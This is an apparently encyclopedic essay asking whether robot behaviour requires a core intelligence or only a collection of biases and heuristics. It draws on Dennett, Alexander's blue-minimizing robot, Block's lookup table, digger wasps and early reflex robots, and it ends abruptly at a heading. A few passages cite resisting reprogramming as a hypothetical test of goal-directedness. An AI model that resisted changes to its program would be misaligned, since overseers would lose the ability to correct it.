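# Whether robot behaviour requires a core of intelligence beyond a collection of biases and heuristics

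## What counts as a bias, a heuristic, a goal and a core

People readily describe robots as having purposes. A cleaning robot covers a floor, avoids the stairs and returns to its dock when the battery runs low, and its owner says that it wants to finish the kitchen before it recharges. The robot may only follow a few fixed rules that connect sensor readings to motor commands, or it may also represent the clean floor and work out how to bring it about. Whether robot behaviour requires that extra part, a core of intelligence behind the rules, is a question for robotics, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated it in 2011 with an imagined robot that fires a laser at anything blue. The question also bears on an older dispute over whether intelligence is one faculty or a bundle of special-purpose parts.

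In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that a machine has a goal only if some range of its behaviour falls under a single description in terms of that goal, and under no single mechanical description. He calls this the unity condition. A thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit fails it, because its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and that one mechanical generalisation covers everything a goal would explain. Bennett therefore thinks it false that the thermostat wants the room at 68 and closes the switch because it thinks this will warm the room, though he grants that this has the right form for an explanation by goals. An animal that gets food by digging, climbing, leaping and keeping still, prompted by many kinds of sights and smells, meets the condition. A chameleon would fail it if one simple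 causal link ran from the position of a fly to the movement of the tongue. Bennett accepts many degrees in between.

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) sets a looser standard, by which a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Treating it this way must also allow predictions the observer couldn't otherwise make, which excludes a lectern that "desires" to stay put. The thermostat barely qualifies, and it is hard to say what its few beliefs are about because nothing in the mechanism ties them to heat. Wired to other sensors and outputs, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore imagines adding to it, for example with an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy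 fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being reorganised, until its internal states can hardly be about anything except the warmth of that room.

Neither account requires a separate reasoner inside the machine. Bennett's condition even favours many unrelated mechanisms, since his clearest case of an animal that wants food is one with a thousand unrelated ways of getting it. A machine could therefore want X without having a core, so goals and cores need separate tests.

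### The sufficiency claim and the removal claim

Arguments about rule-driven robots often slide between two claims.

- The sufficiency claim: a collection of narrow rules can produce what the robot does.
- The removal claim: take the biases away, and a goal-directed reasoner remains.

The sufficiency claim is about what is possible, so one working machine that contains only rules establishes it for whatever that machine does. The claim would be trivial without a limit on the rules, because a long enough table of situations and responses can reproduce any finite stretch of behaviour. The version worth testing allows a manageable number of rules, each useful in a small range of situations, and counts only success in situations the builder did not list. The removal claim is about what a particular machine contains, and settling it requires examining that machine or interfering with it.

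The sufficiency claim and the removal claim can each be true without the other. If a cleaning robot runs on rules alone, the rules suffice, but switching them off leaves a stationary machine, so only the sufficiency claim is true. If the robot also has a planner that is idle while the rules work and takes over when they are switched off, both claims are true. The sufficiency claim is false if no manageable set of rules can do the job, which might be clearing a cluttered room without ever blocking the door. The removal claim is still true if the robot plans the order of work and its habits only make it plan badly. Both claims are false if the planner needs rules of thumb to discard most of the possible orders before it compares the rest, because without those rules it never finishes. Finding a planner in a robot therefore does not show that the job needed one, and a vacuum cleaner that runs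 only on rules is no evidence about what lies beneath another machine's rules.

### Heuristics, policies, world models and goals

A heuristic is a rule that gives a usable answer in some range of situations without working out the best one. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient processes, conscious or not, that ignore part of the information. One example relevant to robots is the gaze heuristic, which *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes in baseball players. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This brings the player to the landing point without any need to calculate it or to consider distance, wind or spin. A wheeled robot with a camera could follow the same rule. The rule works only when the ball is already high in the air.

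A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the action at time *t* as *a*ₜ = π(*z*ₜ), where π is the policy and *z*ₜ is an internal state that the agent updates after each action and observation. Since *z* can hold memories, a policy can be much richer than a reflex. Every robot that acts has a policy. The gaze heuristic is one, and so is the overall behaviour of a machine that plans each step, so the fact that a robot follows a policy doesn't show whether it has goals.

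Murphy treats a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of its actions, as an optional extra. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for one. The system must estimate how things will change, its estimates must describe the outside world rather than score how good a situation is, and they must cover what happens if the robot pushes, grasps or opens something. A cleaning robot's floor plan meets this standard if it is combined with a prediction of where the robot and a chair will be after the robot drives into the chair, but not on its own. Policies fall outside the definition unless they explicitly predict future states or outcomes. For the same reason, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written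 instruction and outputs robot movements, as primarily a policy.

Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions because of their expected outcomes, so that behaviour changes when the outcomes or the ways to reach them change. A goal here is a specific state of the world, a definition that *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* applies to both babies and robots. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) count an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in its causal link to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites a similar pair of tests, called the "belief criterion" and the "desire criterion". To test the cleaning robot, one could disconnect the dock so that driving there no longer charges the battery, or tell the robot that dust in the hall no longer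 matters, and see whether its behaviour changes. Passing these tests is more informative than failing them because, as Balleine and Dezfouli warn, a confused or forgetful agent also fails. A robot with a planner may fail because its camera is dirty, and its behaviour may then look exactly like that of a robot with no planner.

Some researchers doubt that any such test measures a fact about the machine. One proposal counts behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises for a particular outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that if every path in a maze ends in the same black hole, a mouse wandering at random looks identical to one pursuing the black hole perfectly. They also ask how anyone could tell the goal of eating cheese from the goal of eating that piece of cheese, or eating it now.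 They conclude that goal-directedness reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system it describes. Dennett would agree that goal-directedness depends on a model but deny that this makes it subjective, since whether a way of predicting succeeds is an objective fact. The pair of tests avoids part of the difficulty because the experimenter only has to show that altering one outcome alters the behaviour, not name the goal exactly. But the experimenter still has to choose which outcome to alter, so a negative result counts only against the goals the experimenter thought of.

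### Three senses of "bias"

The removal claim turns on a word with several technical meanings, and it becomes a different claim under each.

Used alone, "bias" means a systematic difference between what an agent does and what a stated standard of rationality requires. The usual standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, is to maximise expected utility. Each option has the value V = Σ *pᵢ u*(*xᵢ*), the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by its probability, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest V. A delivery robot that always takes yesterday's corridor, although its records show that the other one is quicker, has a bias of this kind. Its heuristic is the rule it runs, "use the same corridor". The bias is the gap between the result and the standard, which may be zero in a building where yesterday's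 corridor is always the quicker one.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, defines it as every factor, apart from the data, that determines what the learner concludes. If a robot is trained to pick up cups and all the cups are red, its inductive bias determines whether it later reaches for a blue cup or a red ball. Enough evidence can override some of these preferences, but others rule out an answer altogether. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a learner that can only draw straight lines, which will misfit the curve *y* = *x*² however much data it receives.

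The statistical bias of an estimator is the difference between its average estimate and the true value, E[θ̂] − θ. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) notes that statisticians sometimes prefer a biased estimator. A distance sensor that reads two centimetres too long on average is biased in this sense, even if its readings vary little. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this kind of bias with a tight cluster of darts away from the bullseye.

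Philosophers disagree about whether one concept underlies all these uses of "bias". In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) contrasts a functional account, on which bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, with Thomas Kelly's account of bias as systematic departure from a norm. Kelly also allows for a neutral sense, as when a coin is called biased, according to *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Berker (2025) argues against positing a neutral sense in *Comments on Kelly*. The removal claim does not require settling this disagreement, because it depends on what an engineer would actually do to the robot.

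Removing the sensor's statistical bias means subtracting two centimetres from each reading, which makes the robot dock more neatly but reveals nothing about its goals. Removing a learner's inductive bias would leave it no basis for preferring one generalisation to another, and mathematicians have proved that learning beyond the data requires such a preference. In this sense of bias, the removal claim is false of every learner, however sophisticated, so it cannot be used to distinguish a rule-follower from a planner.

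The remaining sense of bias is a departure from a norm. The claim is substantive in this sense, but a departure presupposes a standard, and a standard presupposes an aim. The corridor habit is a bias if only speed matters, but it may be exactly right if people in the building rely on knowing where the robot will be. *Terminal Bias*, a blog essay about the same problem in people, proposes treating biases and values as a continuum, ranked by importance and by how badly each undermines the others. This is reasonable for a person with many values to compare, but it does not help much with a robot when the question is whether it has any values.

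Correcting a departure is also different from deleting the rule that causes it. An engineer could add a rule such as "use the quicker corridor on weekdays", and keep adding rules until the robot met the standard perfectly without containing a reasoner. To test the removal claim fairly, the engineer would have to disable the rule that produces the bias, add nothing, and check whether the robot's choices then follow the outcomes.

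### Four readings of "core"

A core is a single component or process that does the reasoning for many different tasks. Most literally, it is a physically distinct component, such as a planning module or one region of a network. It could also be a process that all tasks share but that is spread across the same parts that handle seeing and steering. Some people mean a general method, typically search over a world model, in which the robot predicts where each available action leads, and where the next actions lead from there, then follows the sequence with the best predicted outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli report that computational accounts of goal-directed action in animals take this form. Designers can build the method in, or a network may acquire it in training. Others use "general intelligence" to mean only the ability to do many different things well, by whatever mechanism.

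| Reading of "core" | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct component | Disabling one part ends reasoning on many tasks and spares simple reactions | Thorough testing finds no part with that effect |
| Shared process | Disturbing one computation upsets reasoning on every task | Damage can remove any one task and leave the others intact |
| General method | Choices change without retraining when an outcome loses its value or a route closes, and altering an internal prediction alters the choice | Old behaviour persists until retraining, and no internal prediction affects the choice |
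| Breadth | Success on many tasks unlike those the robot was built or trained for | Success stops close to the familiar tasks |

Some of this evidence is easy to misread, because removing the battery also ends performance on every task. An experimenter who claims to have found a distinct component therefore has to show that the robot still senses and reacts without it. The readings also don't imply one another. A chess program that searches over a model of the game has the method but lacks the breadth, because it can do nothing else. A robot might use the same method in separate planners for its arm and its wheels, and so have no single component for planning.

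The removal claim requires at least the general method, or something that serves the same function, because whatever remains has to choose actions by their outcomes. Breadth is not enough, because a large collection of narrow rules can also be broad. Anyone who takes a robot's versatility as proof of a core has therefore assumed that the sufficiency claim is false.

Breadth is a poor guide to goals as well. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

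GD = (actual performance − baseline) / (performance with full use of abilities − baseline)

The baseline is a policy that doesn't use the abilities. Suppose random driving cleans 30 per cent of a floor, and a weak robot cleans 70 per cent when its sensors and motors would allow at most 80. Its score is (70 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.8. A robot that can only sweep scores 1 if it sweeps as well as its hardware permits, while one with a hundred skills scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline.

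## The blue-minimizing robot and other thought experiments

The robot in Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) carries a camera and a laser on a turret, and its whole program fits in four lines.

1. Move forward a fixed distance.
2. Sweep the camera and average the red, green and blue values of the pixels.
3. If the blue value passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at whatever part of the world looks blue.
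4. Return to line 1.

Anyone who watched the robot burn one blue object after another would conclude that it exists to rid the world of blue. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security built against terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then moves it to a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The camera passes over the projector, which is not blue enough to trigger the laser. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires, and the laser passes through. This happens every time the robot enters the room, although burning the projector would remove the blue at once.

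In another version, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that blue looks yellow and yellow looks blue. The robot doesn't shoot the person fitting the lens unless they are wearing blue. Afterwards, it doesn't correct for the lens, so it burns yellow things instead of blue ones.

Alexander also imagines a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the source code, so it can learn about the robot only by watching it. It too decides that the robot is a blue-minimizer. Teaching the module how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because none of the four lines of code uses the module. Once the lens is on, the module knows that the robot is burning the wrong things and may feel ashamed. It asks for advice and gets parodies of popular explanations for why people don't do what they say they want: it only pretends to care about blue to gain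 status, it contains several agents who should strike a deal, or it needs to learn techniques for staying on task.

Alexander thinks each of these has part of the answer, but that the basic mistake comes from the name "blue-minimizing robot". A more careful description of the robot's goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue through its current lens except holograms, would only be a curve fitted to its past behaviour. The goal belonged to whoever commissioned the robot, and it was lost when they turned it into code. He calls the robot a behaviour-executor, a system that carries out fixed responses without representing a goal. A utility-maximizer ranks outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected value.

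One reader used the example of a blue-tinted mirror to challenge the suggestion that the robot's goal is simply to shoot at blue things. The robot would fire at its reflection, even though this could destroy the laser it needs to keep shooting.

### Deleting the program line by line

The removal claim holds that taking away the biases leaves a goal-directed reasoner. Alexander gives his robot's whole program, so anyone can test the claim on it by working through the code on paper.

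Deleting the threshold first makes line 3 fire at whatever the camera faces, so the robot burns walls, floor and furniture. It also burns the grey projector, which makes the hologram disappear. This isn't evidence of a hidden blue-minimizer, because the robot burns the projector even if it has been unplugged beforehand. If the firing rule is deleted as well, the robot rolls along, sweeps its camera, computes colour averages and does nothing with them. Without the scan, it only rolls forward until it hits something. The robot's behaviour never depends on how much blue will be left, so the removal claim is false of this robot. Installing the side module wouldn't help, because the deletions would then leave a reasoner that can't move the machine it is attached to.

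Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, proposed a rival robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It represents the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour if it shoots it, and prefers outcomes with fewer blue cells. If *g* is the current grid and *f*(*g*, *a*) is the grid it predicts after action *a*, it chooses

*a*\* = arg maxₐ *U*(*f*(*g*, *a*)), where *U*(*g*) = −(number of blue cells in *g*).

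This robot fires because firing has the best predicted result, not because it has a firing rule. In the hologram room, it shoots the hologram, finds on the next sweep that the cell is still blue, and shoots again.

The same deletions affect the grid robot differently. Without the threshold that marks a cell as blue, every grid contains zero blue cells, so all actions tie and the robot has no reason to fire, whereas Alexander's robot burned everything. Without the scan, the grid robot shoots the blue cells on its last map and then stops, because it predicts that they have all changed colour. Without the prediction about shooting, which is the nearest thing it has to a firing rule, all actions tie again and the robot looks as inert as the stripped version of Alexander's machine.

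But Dai gave his robot only one prediction. If it had also predicted from the start that pressing the projector's switch would clear the blue cells more slowly, and it preferred quick results, it would still begin by shooting the hologram. If an engineer then deletes the false prediction that shooting works, the robot drives to the switch without a rule that sends it there, as the removal claim describes. An engineer can edit the ranking in the same way. If blue cells in the left half of the grid no longer count, the robot stops firing to the left. Alexander's robot has no ranking to edit, so the same change would require a new condition in line 3.

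An observer in the hologram room could not tell these two robots apart, even though the removal claim is true of only one of them.

### Objections to the verdict

Richard Kennaway, a proponent of perceptual control theory, which explains the behaviour of living things by feedback, objected that Alexander had explained the robot's goal and then wrongly concluded that it had none. He compared this to arguing that a thing has no goal because it is made of atoms. A control system acts on a variable to keep it near a reference value. The robot's variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and firing reduces the difference. On this view, the designers' goal is a separate matter, and a robot that can't destroy an object with its laser is still a control system, but the disturbance is too strong for it.

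Kennaway's clearer example is the thermostat. Taken off the wall, it is a switch that responds to temperature, but on the wall it keeps the room's temperature steady. If someone puts a candle near the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder, which would mystify an investigator who didn't know about the thermostat. Pure stimulus and response therefore describes the device poorly in its normal surroundings.

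Alexander replied that a real goal would lead to different behaviour. A robot that aimed to kill terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because that would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimising robot would let the hacker carry on, and wouldn't take the lens off even if it had an arm. He added that if it aimed to minimise the blue it perceived, it would only need to shoot its own camera once. A commenter answered that a system can pursue a goal inefficiently. Alexander eventually granted that the robot has goals by Kennaway's definition, and narrowed his thesis to the claim that they are neither reflective nor independent of context.

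After that concession, much of the dispute is about the word "goal". But the removal claim still fails if we accept Kennaway's use of the word. The goal he describes consists of the firing rule together with a world in which shot objects stop being blue, so removing the rule also removes the goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, gave two reasons for denying that the robot pursues outcomes. It has no model for predicting the results of its choices, and it doesn't steer the world towards any particular state when the context changes. In a later exchange, transcribed in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he said that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having a goal of blending apples. He would suspect it had that goal if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, used wires from a socket to burn its way to the fruit,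 and blended the apples it found, and if it did this in several houses from different starting positions. He treats the pursuit of outcomes as a matter of degree. Game-playing programs like AlphaGo search through possible moves, which in his view makes them more focused on outcomes than people usually are, though only within the game.

Only one of Yudkowsky's two reasons applies to the grid robot. The robot has a model and chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, but with the inverting lens on, it burns yellow objects just as Alexander's robot does.

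The blogger Federico would say that the grid robot has a goal anyway. In *Selfhood bias* (2013), he defines a goal as an optimisation process on a map, the system's own picture of the world. By this definition, a system can have a goal and predictably work against it. For example, a utilitarian who wrongly believes that communism solves world hunger may increase suffering and still be a utilitarian. Alexander's robot has no map and therefore no goal. Describing it as trying to shoot blue objects but hitting holograms is no shorter than saying that it fires at clumps of blue pixels, and less informative.

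Federico's definition is more useful for assessing the removal claim, because a robot can keep its map and ranking after a rule is deleted, even if the map is wrong. Yudkowsky's test matters more to people who have to be around the robot.

Federico also criticizes the side module. If it isn't connected to the laser and the motors, it has no effect on what the robot does, however close to them it sits. If it is connected, we need an explanation of why a program that now has perhaps a trillion lines produces exactly the same behaviour as the original few. This seems right, and it adds to the removal claim the condition that whatever remains must be able to move the robot. Some robots now have a reasoning model whose output reaches the motors, so engineers can check the connection in those robots.

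### People as behaviour-executors

Several readers similarly complained in the comments that the module was a powerless spectator. Alexander answered that the robot is a metaphor for people, whose thoughts and words he took to be by-products of the processes that determine behaviour. One reader wrote that if the robot's program replaced his motor cortex, he would conclude that he had lost control of it, not that he had started to care about blue. Alexander predicted that the reader would instead make up reasons for his movements. He wrote that patients often do this when a surgeon's probe moves their arm, explaining that they had an itch. He gave no source for these cases.

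Alexander developed the comparison in follow-up posts that July. A dieter who sees a cookie feels an urge to eat it. If there were no cookie in sight, only a red button that would teleport one from the shop into the dieter's stomach, Alexander expects the dieter would feel no urge to press it. But the dieter would readily press a green button that removed the urge to eat cookies. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would instead press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the wish. Alexander calls the boy's wish a preference, at least to some degree, but the dieter's only an urge, which he compares to a tornado that destroys towns without wanting to.

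The red button tests whether an outcome still attracts a person without its usual trigger, which is close to testing whether behaviour depends on outcomes. The green button tests whether people want to keep the motive they have. A smoker who crosses town in the rain because the nearest shop has closed is choosing means to an end, but might still be delighted to lose the craving. The green button would then class the craving as an urge, even though it counts as a goal by the usual tests of goal-directed action. Timing also matters, as a reader pointed out. The wish to browse a favourite website is an unwelcome temptation the night before a job interview but acceptable the night after.

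In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander proposes describing people as having several tendencies rather than a single underlying preference. He imagines asking Bob for a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000, and Bob says ten years. Later, when he has forgotten the question, Bob gives a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 five years. Shown both answers, he will probably be embarrassed and change them. An equation could predict Bob's sentences from the thief's wealth, the sum stolen, how hungry Bob is and whether the local team has won, but Bob would be horrified by it and would have it removed from his brain if he could. Alexander therefore prefers to say that Bob has tendencies to answer ten in the first case and five in the second, and others towards consistency, fairness and compassion. The nearest thing to a preference is a tendency that Bob keeps after comparing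 it with the others and revising what he can't endorse.

If this is right, the removal claim is false of Bob as well. When he is embarrassed, his tendency towards consistency overrides his prejudice, rather than uncovering a correct prison sentence that the prejudice was hiding. If that tendency were removed too, the ten-year and five-year sentences would both stand. Alexander doesn't prove that people are like this, but the example shows that a person can correct a bias without already having the right answer stored underneath, and the same would hold for a robot.

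### Predicting a machine by assuming that it wants something

Alexander readily uses the language of goals where it works. When he plays the strategy game *Civilization IV* against the computer, he can't compute its next move from its code, which he guesses is thousands or millions of lines long, so he assumes that it wants to win. He expects it to attack an undefended city near the border and to build pikemen if he builds a lot of cavalry. He is usually right. Doctors similarly assume that a heart will mostly behave in ways that help it pump blood, without going through every reflex that controls it.

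Dennett calls this method of prediction the intentional stance. He distinguishes it from the physical stance, which bases predictions on the laws of physics and the state of the parts, and from the design stance, which bases them on what the system's builders made it to do. With the hologram, the design stance succeeds and the intentional stance fails. Anyone who has read the four lines expects the laser to pass through the hologram, while anyone relying on the supposed goal expects the robot to target the projector.

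Dennett and Alexander draw different conclusions when the intentional stance does succeed. Alexander considers treating people as utility-maximizers a simplification that we use because the real mechanism is too complicated, whereas Dennett holds that being reliably predictable in this way is what it is to have beliefs and desires. One reader pointed out that if goals are a convenient fiction, as Alexander claims, then beliefs presumably are too, including his belief that goals are a fiction.

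Alexander had also pointed out that the robot's "goal" isn't a line in its program. Another reader objected that this is a poor test of whether something is real. No single bit in an image file is the red of a particular pixel, yet the pixel is red. A preference could likewise be spread across a whole brain, the reader argued, and people who deny that preferences exist should produce a model that predicts behaviour better without them. A different exchange shows how little we can learn from the lines of code about whether the robot has a goal. Someone suggested that the comparison with the threshold looks at least remotely like a goal, and another person replied by describing a robot whose blue signal runs through an amplifier straight to the laser. That robot behaves in much the same way but contains no comparison.

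These objections seem correct, but they show only that a goal could be spread across the machine. Such a goal should still affect what happens when someone interferes with the machine, and the deletions in Alexander's robot revealed no such effect.

### Block's lookup table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that two machines with the same behaviour need not be equally intelligent, as they would have to be if predicting behaviour were all that mattered. It defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, against behaviourism, which defines intelligence by what a system does or would do. An influential behaviourist definition is Alan Turing's test of 1950, in which a judge in one room converses by teletype. Block discusses this definition in a text used in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*.

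Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It answers as an intelligent person would until the stored conversations run out. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because people did all the thinking when they compiled the conversations.

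No one could build Block's machine. If the judge had only ten things to say at each of a hundred turns, its table would need to hold 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block is arguing about what the word "intelligent" means, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. The practical impossibility matters more for robots, and tables of this size are why the sufficiency claim needs its limit on the number of rules.

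*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, faults the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. The objection has some merit, since a table of one-hour conversations contains no replies for the second hour. Block could answer with a longer table, but the same objection would apply when that table ran out. The effect of damage distinguishes the machine from a person more clearly. Deleting one entry silences the machine at one point in one conversation and leaves every other conversation unchanged. It is hard to think of an injury that would do the same to a person.

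### The wasp that did not always repeat itself

Philosophers have often used the female digger wasp, of the genus *Sphex*, to make the same point as Alexander's robot. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in as if to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again to check. In the version that Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp did this forty times in a row and never pulled the cricket straight in. Dennett quoted it repeatedly, and Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

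Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the retelling had simplified it. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but in the same account he described wasps from another colony of the same species that gave up the routine after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the test on an American wasp, which also gave up the routine. Wooldridge, an engineer, apparently found the story in a 1931 popular science book that gave both results in a single paragraph, and he left out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name. Keijzer also collects later field studies by Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann.

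| Study | Wasps | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | First colony | Repeated every time, in one case forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Second colony | Dragged the prey straight in, many after two or three repeats |
| Peckhams, around 1900 | One wasp, on three days | Took it straight in after seven repeats at most |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then straight in |
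| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke the loop, 9 stopped for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also have a use. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and seize the prey. Teschner pointed out that older reports, such as Fabre's, don't make clear whether those wasps did the same. Brockmann thought that the repetition protects against prey getting stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. One of Teschner's wasps nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar slid away each time she let go to turn round. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, and held it with her legs while she turned.

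These results do not prove that a wasp has a plan. A second rule, such as "skip the visit after several interruptions", would also break the loop, and Baerends himself explained the flexibility by a hierarchy of internal states that each permit certain actions. The behaviour of the wasp on the slope is harder to explain this way, but it is a single case. The results do refute the claim that digger wasps in general are as rigid as the one in the story. Alexander could be certain how his robot would behave because he had written its whole program, but a wasp's behaviour has to be checked by observation, and Keijzer shows that many authors relied on one quotation from Wooldridge instead.

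### Whether enough biases add up to intelligence

The examples so far use rigid behaviour as evidence that there is no intelligence behind it. *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short essay by the London AI company Conjecture, argues that the intelligence is in the rules themselves. It proposes that cognitive biases each exploit some regularity of the world, and that once enough of them had accumulated, they combined into human general intelligence. Evolution could find local regularities one at a time far more easily than a way to reason from first principles. Culture then added further layers, as people used intuitions about whom to trust to decide whom to learn from. Science works piecemeal too. Darwin built his theory from similarities between species and a vague sense that the world was very old, without knowing the molecular mechanism.

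Most of these "biases" are heuristics as this report uses the term. The essay supports the sufficiency claim because it treats a collection of narrow rules as enough for intelligence. It also contradicts the removal claim, since a person without those rules would have nothing left to reason with.

The difficulty is the step from many rules to general intelligence. Conjecture writes that "somehow, it was enough", and offers human beings as the example, but whether humans have a core of intelligence is the point in dispute. Someone who believes in a core can accept the whole evolutionary history and reply that evolution gradually assembled a general ability to plan, among other things. The essay also describes evolution, culture and science as directed searches. Search is a general method, so the argument may only move the core from the individual brain to the process that shaped it. That would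 still be an interesting result for robotics, because the general reasoning would happen in the workshop or the training run, and the robot would contain only what that reasoning produced.

### What the definitions commit us to

Thought experiments can show what someone has to accept after choosing a definition. The definitions give the following results for Alexander's robot and Dai's grid robot.

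| Test for having a goal | Alexander's robot | Grid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts to keep some variable near a reference value | Passes | Passes |
| Brings about the same result when lenses or holograms change the situation | Fails | Fails |
| Chooses by ranking outcomes on an internal map | Fails | Passes |
| Resists changes to its own program | Fails | Fails |

The first test implies that thermostats have goals, and the third implies that a robot can have a goal and still shoot at a hologram forever. If having a goal requires resisting reprogramming, a planner that finds ingenious ways round every obstacle has no goal when its map leaves out its own code. Anyone who judges intelligence by conversation alone can deny that Block's table is intelligent only by finding fault with its replies.

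The thought experiments can't establish which kind of program a real machine runs. Alexander and Dai stipulated the programs inside their robots, and the robots behaved the same way. Watching for longer may not help, because a later theorem shows that the same behaviour can fit many different combinations of goals and biases. An imagined robot also can't show how much a manageable set of rules will do in a real room, where the floor is uneven and people move the chairs.

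## Robots built from reflexes, from the 1940s to household cleaners

Long before Alexander imagined his robot, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built real machines that were comparably simple. He made the first two, Elmer and Elsie, in Bristol in 1948 and 1949, and people called them tortoises because of their shells. Each had three wheels, a photocell, a switch that closed when the shell hit something, one motor for driving and one for steering, and two vacuum tubes to amplify the signals. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and the photocell together, so the tortoise looped around the room while it scanned for light. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards the lamp. A very bright light started the steering again, and it veered off. When the shell hit a chair leg, the circuit oscillated and stopped responding to light, so the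 tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it came free.

Some of the tortoises' behaviours had no dedicated circuit. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its amplifier lost sensitivity, and the bright lamp inside its hutch no longer drove it away. It therefore returned to the hutch when it needed charging, although nothing in the machine represented the hutch or the battery. Walter also fitted a small lamp on the front that went out whenever the steering motor stopped. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection stopped the motor, which put the lamp out. Without the reflection, the motor restarted and the lamp lit again. The tortoise flickered and jigged at its reflection, and Walter remarked that in an animal this might be taken as a sign of self-awareness.

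The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), ranks Walter's machines with the imaginary ones in the early chapters of *Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. One of Braitenberg's vehicles has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each rear wheel. Each sensor drives one motor, and more light means more speed. If *v*_L and *v*_R are the speeds of the left and right wheels and *d* is the distance between them, the vehicle turns at the rate

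ω = (*v*_R − *v*_L)/*d*,

where a positive value is a turn to the left. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one 4. Each unit of light adds one centimetre per second, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart.

When each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, ω = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2 radians per second. The vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at about 11 degrees per second, and slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg called this vehicle a coward. When the wires are crossed, ω = (6 − 4)/10 = +0.2, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp, speeds up as the light gets stronger, and hits it. He called this one aggressive. It drives in circles if one of the crossed wires is cut, and stands still if both are. Braitenberg concluded that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism from its behaviour, because observers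 tend to assume the mechanism is more complex than it is.

The economist Herbert Simon had made a related point in 1969 about an ant on a beach. The ant only steers round whatever is in front of it, so most of the complexity of its path comes from the beach. Simon speculated that the same might be true of people, but Brooks notes that within two pages he had narrowed human behaviour to arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The ant makes the sufficiency claim more plausible, since a small set of rules can produce varied behaviour if the surroundings are varied. It also suggests that such rules should fail wherever the right action depends on something the ant can't sense from where it stands.

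### Allen with its layers removed

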